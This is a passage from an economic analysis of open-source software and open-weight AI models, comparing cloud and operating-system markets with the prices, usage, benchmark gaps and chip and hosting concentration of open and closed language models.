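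Users can fork a project if they dislike its owner, but forks take a lot of work to maintain. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 567 organisations, which on average maintained 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each for every release. Companies with more than 5,000 employees spent 11,152 hours per release cycle, about what six people work in a year. The foundation wants companies to contribute their changes instead, so it has a reason to stress how much work forks take, but most of these forks must be tiny compared with a fork of Chromium.

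OpenStack and PostgreSQL turned out very differently even though no single company owns either, and the best explanation is the capital needed to run them. A customer unhappy with a PostgreSQL host can run the database on one ordinary computer, but replacing AWS with OpenStack takes a building full of machines.

Apache differs from Kubernetes in that an open protocol, HTTP, covered everything a browser needed from a server. No such standard covers a cloud's permissions or Amazon's DynamoDB database. Christopher Kelty, an anthropologist who has written a book on free software, illustrated the difference in Savage Minds' *Free Software and Free Services* (2008). If a colleague has a file that Word won't open, he can find a free program to convert it. He can't do that with a web service, because he has neither the software nor the format.

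Chromium shows that a published standard may not be enough, since web developers treat Chrome's behaviour as the real one.

Seven cases can't cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no factors, so the record can't establish how much each factor matters. Capital probably explains most of what happened in the cloud, and Google's steering probably explains most of what happened on phones.

### Linux and Windows in the same cloud

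This evidence doesn't establish what open source caused, because there is no internet without open source to compare with. The closest available comparison is the market for server operating systems, where an open product and a proprietary one compete in the same data centres. The CMA's *Appendix R* gives worldwide shares for that market, again as ranges.

| What was counted | Windows Server | Linux |
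|---|---|---|
| Systems installed in public clouds, 2022 | 20–30% | 70–80% |
| Operating-system revenue in public clouds, 2023 | 60–70% | 30–40% |
| Systems installed elsewhere, mostly on companies' own premises, 2022 | 70–80% | 20–30% |

The CMA gave the revenue figures little weight, partly because they leave out free copies of Linux, but this comparison is meant to capture the effect of those copies. The midpoints of the ranges imply that Windows earned more than five times as much per installation as Linux. This estimate is rough because the two rows cover different years and the revenue data overstate Microsoft's share for other reasons too.

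Every Windows Server customer that told the CMA what else it ran also used Linux. Even so, some said they were unlikely to move if Windows became 5% more expensive, because other programs required it or because they would have to retrain staff and rebuild applications. One customer that wanted to depend less on Windows said this could take years. A free alternative down the corridor did little for programs that only run on Windows. It also didn't protect AWS and Google from Microsoft's licence terms. (Google Cloud says Microsoft's terms can make Windows Server up to five times as expensive on a rival's cloud. Microsoft told the CMA that Amazon and Google could still compete profitably.)

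If every server operating system had been proprietary, Amazon could still have opened its cloud in 2006. Its first Windows machines cost a quarter more than its smallest Linux ones, so customers might have paid about that much extra. Without competition from Linux, Microsoft might have charged even more. But once Microsoft wanted its own cloud, it could have set the price AWS paid for an operating system it couldn't run without. The cloud market would probably still have needed enormous data centres, and it would also have had a bottleneck in the operating system.

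Sun or IBM might have sold Unix for cheap Intel machines, and Google could have written its own operating system. Data-centre costs would have favoured large firms in any of these cases.

Apache made less difference to the web, because HTTP was already public. Android, though open, may even have made the search market more concentrated. Without it, more manufacturers might have used Microsoft's phone system, where most searches didn't go to Google. Phones would probably have cost more without Android, but this case counts against the idea that open code always weakens a dominant firm.

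### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to estimate the cost of a world without open source in *The Value of Open Source Software*, an early 2024 Harvard Business School working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation. Hoffmann (2025) explains in *Public property as an economic factor* that the hard part was finding out who uses a program that anyone can copy without telling anybody. The team combined a census of the open-source components inside software that companies sell with a dataset of the open-source software behind companies' websites.

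"The Value of Open Source Software" estimates that paying programmers to rewrite every widely used open-source package once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the estimate rises to $8.8 trillion. (Wladawsky-Berger gives the range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.) Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so by this estimate they would have spent about three and a half times as much without open source.

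Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that hardly any company would write its own copy. If 2,000 companies use a program that cost $1 million to write, the main method counts $2 billion. In practice, one firm would write a replacement and sell it, perhaps for $5,000 a copy, and the companies would pay $10 million in total. The working paper tries a version of this calculation in an appendix, and Whitacre reads the total as $177 million, which would make the effect on software spending almost zero.

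That figure seems too low. It is less than a twentieth of the $4.15 billion it would cost to write the packages, so even if customers paid it every year, sellers would need over 23 years to recover their costs. The $8.8 trillion makes more sense as a ceiling, because a program's only seller could charge each customer up to what it would cost that customer to write its own. Competition among many sellers would push the price towards each customer's share of the cost of writing the program once. How much open source saved therefore depends on how many firms would have sold replacements, which is unknown.

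Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, points out that the estimate excludes operating systems and apparently web browsers, so it leaves out Linux, Android and probably Chromium. The estimate also measures the costs that companies avoided, but not whether customers kept the savings or a dominant host collected them through higher prices.

There is better evidence that open source helps new companies start. Hoffmann cites a 2021 study by Wright, Nagle and Greenstein that found a 1% rise in a country's contributions to open projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, led to 0.2% to 0.4% more technology start-ups. The effect was strongest in richer and better-educated countries.

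### Did open source work?

People who say open source won usually mean something more modest than that it checked the power of large firms. Software Maxims' *How FOSS Won and Why It Matters* credits open source with letting programmers get round their employers' purchasing departments. They could use a good program the same day and save money, and the program's author could publish it without a company, a lawyer or a sales team. In Slashdot's *FreeBSD Contributor Mocks Gloomy Predictions for the Open Source Movement* (2024), a long-time programmer says the movement "has won what it wanted" and that today's frustrations have little to do with those of 1991.

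On those terms they are right, and the timing supports them. Stallman started GNU 23 years before Amazon rented out its first virtual machine, so nobody could have designed the licences with hyperscalers in mind. But Stallman wanted users to control their own computing, and Behlendorf wanted to stop a single company from owning the web's protocols, so the claim that "it was never meant to do that" fits one part of the movement better than the others.

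Kelty and Shreeharsh Kelkar judge the movement by Stallman's aim and conclude that it failed. In *Afterword::Recompiling*, Kelty (2011) wrote that the ideals of free software become harder even to imagine once companies host everyone's programs and data. However much open source Google uses, "there is but one Gmail, and they control it absolutely." By 2013 Kelty had declared that there was no free software, a line that Kelkar took up in October 2026 in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*.

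Kelkar's explanation starts before the movement, when the first computer users were mostly research labs and other organisations that wrote much of their own software. Manufacturers often supplied the source code with the machine, and AT&T licensed Unix for $150 to $800 to universities, which adapted it to their needs. Users were often programmers, so the right to change the code was useful to nearly everyone who had it. Most people who use computers now can't program. Kelkar concludes that open source freed developers instead of users, but doesn't consider this a betrayal, because the world changed around the movement. *freedoms-for-who, revisited briefly* (2025) similarly calls the movement's four standard freedoms "extremely developer-focused".

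Kelty had resisted part of this argument in 2008, when a reader of Savage Minds told him that the real divide was between people who can program and people who can't. Kelty answered that free software exists to help people learn, with decades of public documentation and strangers willing to explain it. He then admitted that he couldn't use any of the three music-making programs on his own laptop from the One Laptop per Child project, which made open, child-friendly machines.

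Kelty's question is the right one for anyone who hopes openness will limit a powerful firm's control, because the right to copy software is of little use to people who can't run the copy. The criticism is weaker on price and choice, because people who had never seen source code could still switch from Internet Explorer to Firefox or buy a phone that cost less because Android was free.

Other critics think open source helped the giants grow. An essay in the magazine Logic calls open source's victory "pyrrhic" because companies adopted its method of developing software but dropped the objection to owning software. Muni Town's *Open Source Power* makes the economic case by applying Spolsky's point about complements to hosting. It argues that anyone who sells software without owning the hardware becomes "an infrastructural subletter" with shrinking margins.

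MongoDB is a counterexample, since it rents its machines from the hyperscalers and keeps growing. A saving available to everyone also doesn't by itself raise anyone's market share. Google and Amazon got Linux for free, but so did every company that lost to them, and Microsoft built the second-largest cloud while owning a proprietary operating system. Free software probably had more influence on which firms became dominant than on whether any did. Without it, Sun and Microsoft would have been in a stronger position, and Google and Amazon would have had to pay them.

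### Expectations for a new open layer

If the seven cases are a fair guide, the following predictions should hold for the next technology to be made open, though each could turn out to be wrong.

1. Where several independent hosts offer the same open version, its price will fall close to the cost of running it. High margins that last for years despite many hosts would count against this.
2. New suppliers will enter the open layer quickly, but the largest firms in the layer below will keep their share if entering it takes heavy capital. If the three largest hosts lost ten points of combined share within five years, and the open layer was the main reason, the expectation would be wrong.
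3. A firm that writes most of the code will hold something back once others earn money from it, whether by a stricter licence, slower releases or closed companion products. Firms that are behind in a neighbouring market are the likeliest exceptions, as Google was in the cloud when it gave Kubernetes to a foundation.
4. Forks that win many users will come mainly from companies that already employ programmers and already have customers to offer the fork to.
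5. Customers will switch suppliers about as rarely as the closed parts of their systems dictate, however portable the open part is. A switching rate well above the cloud's 1% a year, among customers who still depend on one supplier's proprietary database or permissions, would be good evidence against this.

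## Open-weight AI models: prices, usage and the gap to closed models

Since 2023, many developers have published large language models (AI systems that write text and code) that anyone can download, while the best-known American firms have mostly sold closed ones. The prices and market shares of the two kinds provide an early test of the expectations above.

### What the developer hands over

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. An open-weight release contains the trained weights and enough information to run the model. Anyone who downloads it can run the model on their own machines, adapt it with a little more training (fine-tuning) and, under most licences, sell access to it. A closed model runs only on the computers of its developer and a few licensed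 partners.

Developers of open-weight models usually do not release their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

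A programmer with the Linux source code can rebuild the whole system on one computer. Rebuilding a language model takes far more money, as well as the training data, which open-weight developers usually don't release. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, said the computing for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, though some analysts doubt that figure. The Stanford AI Index estimated $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites both figures. Developers can therefore adapt an existing open-weight model, but only those who can pay for training can make a much better one.

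### The main releases since 2023

OpenAI published its first language model in full and its second in stages, then kept the weights of GPT-3 and most later models secret. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. Somebody leaked them a week later. Meta first tried to have the copies taken down, but on 18 July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls Llama 2 the first open model to approach the best models of the time. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with their own open models.

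On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, at less than a twentieth of the price of o1's preview version. Alibaba released Qwen3 that April, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI returned to open models with gpt-oss, which can run on consumer graphics cards.

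The strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5 in February, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April. On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and said the weights would follow. By October Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, the top open model on one set of hacking tests.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure the gap in points on a test scale or in months since a closed model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so any single comparison is weak evidence of the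 gap's size.

Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a similar composite, its Intelligence Index, which covers reasoning, coding, scientific knowledge and office work. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open models held the next four. The best open model was three points behind the leader.

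Mozilla also used data from METR, an evaluation group that measures the longest task a model can complete half the time, in hours of human work. For closed models, that length has doubled every five and a half months. Mozilla estimated that open models lag by 4.4 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. When the best closed model can handle a twelve-hour task, the best open one can handle about seven hours' work.

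| Measure | What it covers | Date | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| The same index | One day's leaders | 1 September 2026 | 5 points |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Reasoning, coding, knowledge, office work | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| The same index | One day's leaders | 1 September 2026 | 3 points |
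| METR task length | Longest task done half the time | 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | Hacking skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The June figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks the index, and the cyber figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A British government institute made a similar estimate of four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

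The true gap is probably somewhat wider than the general indices suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public tests with eight whose questions are secret, and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, argues that many of the closed models' recent gains don't show up on public tests.

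The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3 came first in a contest where developers vote on website designs without knowing which model made them. On a test of professional work, Anthropic's closed Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which implies that Fable 5's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons.

Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may partly explain how open developers keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Nobody has settled whether the accusation is true.

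Taboga doubts that distillation can close the gap on long tasks. A distilled copy learns from the situations the original got into, but it has to work in the situations its own mistakes lead to. If it strays from the original's path with probability *ε* at each step, the chance that it strays at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*. With a 1% chance at each step, this is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. Once it strays, it has no examples of how to recover. A copy could still score well on tests made of short questions, which are the tests buyers usually look at.

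### What a token costs

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and set separate prices per million tokens of input and output. Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use one account to send requests to hundreds of models from competing hosts.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied its prices and usage from May to September 2025. (Nagle also worked on the $8.8 trillion estimate and holds posts at the Linux Foundation and MIT.) Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek V3 there at competing prices, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five sellers offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests Anthropic set it. So far this fits the expectation that many independent hosts drive an open product's price down towards the cost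 of running it.

The size of the price difference is less clear, because Nagle and Yue give two ratios and later writers have mixed them up. Weighting each model by its use, they found that closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, which makes closed models about eight times as expensive. They also say that open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, or about a sixth. MIT Sloan's summary uses the first comparison ("87% less"), while Taboga writes "six times" but quotes the $1.86 and $0.23 prices, which give eight. The two ratios may differ because of how the weeks were averaged. Both use input prices only.

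Their revenue figures, which include output, support the lower ratio. Closed models had 79% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, so each closed token brought in about six times as much as an open one.

For a company that uses 100 billion tokens a month, the input prices give these bills:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | $1.86 | $186,000 |
| Open, at the average price | $0.23 | $23,000 |
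| Open, at 15.66% of the closed price | $0.29 | $29,000 |

Either way, the company would save around $1.9 million a year, enough to pay several engineers to manage the change. Its real bills would be higher, since output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens.

Open models aren't always cheap, however. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. K3 also uses more words. Running the Artificial Analysis test suite cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Fable 5. The cheapest model in Taboga's comparison was a closed one, xAI's Grok 4.5, at $640, compared with $712 for the open GLM-5.2.

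By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest model as good as the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Then, on 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Its customers can respond by taking the same open weights to another host, which Anthropic's customers can't do.

### Who uses them on OpenRouter

In mid-2025 most OpenRouter customers still chose closed models. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million there, while DeepSeek's brought in $76,000. Nagle and Yue calculated that an open model got 63% to 88% less use than a closed one with similar prices and test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, got far more use than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, although the Alibaba model did better on graduate-level science questions and coding and cost 18 cents per million tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1.

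Customers worldwide would have saved an estimated $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. This estimate depends heavily on treating test scores as a full measure of quality. It also assumes that OpenRouter's customers resemble customers elsewhere and that the cheap hosts could have handled all the extra work at the same price. Customers were already saving between $350 million and $1.2 billion by using open models.

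The split then changed quickly. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, put open models at about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. (The study came from OpenRouter and one of its investors.) Taboga has the figures for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All tokens, trillions | Four US labs' closed models, trillions | Their share |
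|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the last six months of the table, use of the four labs' closed models nearly tripled, while use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Those other models include closed ones from other companies, so open models' share was below 77%. But in August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

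Spending has shifted to open models much less than usage has. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data on what customers actually paid. In the week of 13 April 2026, open models handled 48.4% of tokens and earned 15.3% of revenue. That revenue share is well above the roughly 4% in Nagle and Yue's data, but closed models still earned about five times as much per token. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration among all developers on OpenRouter rose from about 2,000 in January 2024 to 3,400 when measured in dollars, but fell from 1,500 to 1,100 when measured in tokens. Customers have moved a lot of cheap work to open models but still pay a few closed developers for the expensive work.

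Switching models on OpenRouter takes little more than changing a name in the request, and seven in ten accounts have used at least two providers. Even so, only 36% of applications used more than one model in the latest month. Closed and open models retain new users at almost the same rate, about 5% after twelve weeks. Customers do switch when it is this easy, which supports the idea that switching costs are a large part of why only 1% of cloud customers change provider each year.

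### What OpenRouter leaves out

OpenRouter handles a small share of the market, just under 1% in 2025 according to Nagle and Yue and about 2% in 2026 according to Borri and colleagues. If every OpenRouter token outside the four labs' closed models in July had gone to an open model, open models would have processed about 194 trillion tokens there that month. Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion a month in May, over sixteen times as many.

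OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. People who sign up for a marketplace of models like to compare them, and large companies often buy closed models directly from the developer or a cloud provider. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data partly because they think it favours models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. However, the data also understates the use of open models, because it omits those that companies run on their own machines. It also omits ordinary chatbot subscriptions, where closed models are very strong.

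Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed developers in 2026 and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, including half who used both. These figures count any use, so a developer who tries an open model once a month and spends $50,000 on Claude counts equally for both. Open models reached production, meaning use in a working product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. This finding is more persuasive because it is unfavorable to open models and Mozilla wants open AI to succeed. Bigger companies got closed models into production more often than small ones did, but size made no such difference for open models. The most common complaints were computing costs (27%) and worries about security, privacy or compliance (26%).

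Nagle and Yue take their preferred estimate of the whole market, $35.1 billion in 2025, from a survey of technical leaders at 150 companies by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. They use the survey only for total spending, and it doesn't confirm that companies divide their money as OpenRouter's customers do.

### How share prices reacted to R1 and K3

Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices just before and after investors reacted to two Chinese releases, R1 and K3. For R1 he used the closing prices of 24 and 27 January 2025, because the market took several days to respond. For K3 he used those of 15 and 17 July 2026.

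| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga thinks investors learned different things from the releases of R1 and K3. R1 seemed to show that a strong model needed far less computing, which was bad news for Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. K3 cost nearly as much to use as its closed rivals, so it mainly added another competitor. That most hurt Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 had been the best open model until then. Alibaba also makes AI models, but it has many other sources of income, including shops and a cloud business, and its shares barely moved.

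Other news could explain much of this. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga did not try to separate these effects and calls the figures descriptive. The contrast between the episodes also depends partly on two companies that were not yet listed during the first. The difference between Zhipu and Alibaba within the same three days is better evidence, though it comes from a handful of firms.

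Taboga concludes that open models move profits around the industry instead of removing them. Customers pay for a working service, which includes the weights but also the software that connects the model to their files and tools, security guarantees and someone to hold responsible. Publishing weights gives a rival none of the rest. Taboga finds the same pattern in the history of open-source software. But customers leave closed models when the saving is large enough, as the start-up Lindy did when it moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

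His evidence from after the releases fits this reading but doesn't establish it. Use of the four labs' closed models grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in a year. Neither figure measures the profits of the companies that make models. Borri and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter fell by about half between January 2024 and April 2026, so some of the money has probably gone to customers.

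Björkegren ran a similar test on government bonds, using 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term interest rates fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. This might mean investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow and invest. With so few releases, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

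### Concentration among the open developers

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads from Hugging Face. Volunteers and small groups then took much of their share, and by most measures concentration fell until 2024. It began to rise again in 2025. Longpre and colleagues found that, in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had 14% of downloads of models less than a year old, and that China's share of these downloads had passed that of the United States, at 17.1% to 15.8%.

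The download shares listed for the ten largest developers imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 500, a little above the Linux kernel's 350 and far below the regulators' threshold of 1,800. But the largest entry, with 16.4%, is a community that repackages other people's models to run on ordinary computers. Crediting its downloads to the original makers would change the index.

Paid use looks more concentrated. Aubakirova and colleagues counted the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in the year to November 2025. DeepSeek had 14.4 trillion, Qwen 5.6 trillion and Meta 4.0 trillion. The top ten developers' totals give a concentration index of nearly 2,400. The index was higher in late 2024, when two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model traffic. A year later, no single model had more than about a quarter. Interconnects nonetheless calls the adoption of open models "brutally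 concentrated", because many developers compete and few get much use.

This kind of concentration gives a developer little power over price, for the same reason that Apache's huge share gave it none. DeepSeek can raise the price of its own service, but not the prices other hosts charge to run its weights. Users depend on these few companies mainly for the next model, and no licence obliges a developer to release that model's weights. OpenAI released its closed GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index, against 141 for the largest gpt-oss model. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept Qwen3-Max, with about a trillion parameters, closed.

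## Who controls the chips and software that run open-weight models

An open-weight model is distributed as a set of very large files. To use it, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory, run a program that applies them (inference software) and do billions of multiplications for every token. A company with thousands of users also needs machines that run day and night and engineers to maintain them.

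Most buyers want more than that. Taboga describes what usually surrounds a model in a finished product. A harness is the program that writes the prompts, calls the model repeatedly and handles its failures, as Anthropic's Claude Code does for programmers. It gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code. A search system supplies recent facts, because the model's training doesn't cover later events. Programmers have published open-source harnesses and inference software, but running a model also requires physical chips, which can't be downloaded.

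### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model takes up depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one. Eight bits make a byte, so at 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a trillion bytes, or 1,000 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead, a technique called quantisation, halves the memory but may reduce the model's quality.

The table applies this to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and to Qwen3.8-27B, a popular small model from Alibaba. The last column counts Nvidia H100s, data-centre accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An accelerator is a chip that specialises in the arithmetic AI needs.

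| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100s to hold it, 8 bits / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 35 / 18 |
| A one-trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 13 / 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 1 / 1 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). At $30,000 each, 35 would cost just over $1 million, not including servers and networking. The small model at 4 bits fits on a good laptop.

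Speed also depends on how fast a processor can read its memory. It has to read the weights again for every token, and on personal machines this often takes longer than the arithmetic (Lee, Li and Widder 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could write at most about seven tokens a second with the 13.5-gigabyte model. An H100 reads more than thirty times as fast. Many large models need less reading because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion, since the next token may need different ones.

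Renting 35 H100s to run Kimi K3 privately would cost a company $63,000 a month at $2.50 an hour each, a round figure. Moonshot's launch prices average $6 per million tokens for a customer that sends three tokens for each one it gets back, so the same $63,000 would buy about 10.5 billion tokens. A company that uses fewer than that in a month saves money by buying from a host and doesn't have to hire engineers for the machines. So for the largest open models, most customers' realistic fallback is another host.

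### Who owns the computing capacity

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. It measures capacity in H100 equivalents, based on how many simple operations each chip can do per second. Google alone holds about 25% of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four split their 46% evenly, the five companies' shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,150, below the regulators' threshold of 1,800. An uneven split would give a higher index.

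The five companies' share rose even though newcomers had many new chips to bid for. Total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips from a year ago make up less than a third of today's total, so owning them does little to protect a company's share. But demand exceeds supply, and Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

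Ownership is only a rough guide to who can run open models. Meta has no cloud business, so outsiders can't rent its chips. Google uses much of its capacity for its own models, search and advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which judges that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest renters-out of AI chips, as they are of ordinary computers. (All these figures rely on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and leave out chips smuggled into China.)

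### Why CUDA kept its place

Chip making is far more concentrated than chip ownership. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) describes how Nvidia went from selling mainly graphics chips for video games to dominating the market for high-end AI chips in data centres. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia receives 80% to 90% of the revenue from AI accelerators, AMD about 7% and Intel 1.5%. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index between 6,500 and 8,150. Nvidia's share of installed capacity must be lower, because Google designs the chips for about three-quarters of its own capacity, and those chips provide nearly a fifth of the world's capacity.

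Nvidia's position rests partly on CUDA, the proprietary system for programming its chips, which it introduced in 2007. AI researchers seldom write CUDA code themselves. Most use PyTorch, an open-source framework that Meta started and a foundation now runs. When a researcher's code multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a routine written for the chip in use. On an Nvidia chip, that routine usually comes from closed libraries that Nvidia tunes for each new generation of chips.

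AMD has added its own routines to PyTorch. But researchers have also hand-written many specialized routines in CUDA, and someone has to rewrite and tune each one for other chips. New methods therefore tend to work on Nvidia hardware first. Meta's code for running the first LLaMA used PyTorch with CUDA, so users needed an Nvidia card even though PyTorch was open. Android app developers similarly depended on Google Play services.

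Very large buyers can afford to use chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's, and OpenAI and Meta have each promised to take six gigawatts of AMD's, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. These companies run a few models on enormous numbers of identical machines, so they can spread the cost of rewriting code. A small host that offers a hundred models from different developers can't, so Nvidia is probably its safest choice.

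AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads make it easier to leave Nvidia by imitating CUDA. Each has written a programming language whose functions correspond to CUDA's, so open code written for Nvidia can work on their chips with small changes. Amazon did something similar when it copied MongoDB's interface. But Nvidia still decides what the functions are, and the others have to keep up with its changes.

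### Hosts and price competition

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to open-weight models alongside closed models from their partners. Independent hosts also sell access to open-weight models, which they run on chips they own or rent, sometimes from those three companies. Because all these hosts run the same weights, switching between them is much simpler than moving a company's database.

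Taboga argues that the cost of renting accelerators limits what hosts can charge. As an invented example, suppose a host rents a chip for $2.50 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second across all its customers. That is 3.6 million tokens an hour, at 69 cents per million. If the chip sits idle half the time, the cost per million doubles. A cloud provider that owns its chips and spends $1.50 an hour on each could serve a million tokens for 42 cents. Competition among independent hosts would push the price towards 69 cents, and the cloud provider would make 28 cents of that whether it served the customer itself or rented the chip to the host. The database companies had the same problem with AWS.

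The sixteen companies that sold access to DeepSeek V3 in 2025 competed on price, but outsiders can't tell how close their prices were to cost because hosts keep their margins private. A low price may also mean a slightly worse product, since a host can halve its memory needs by storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 8.

One firm may also control the marketplace where hosts compete. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which runs such a marketplace, in August 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026).

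### Moonshot's shortage of capacity

Taboga reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. K3 was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's size and the shortage of computing capacity may each explain part of the difference.

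Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of about $300 million in June. In the following quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than Moonshot's annual recurring revenue every three days. American export controls also limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy.

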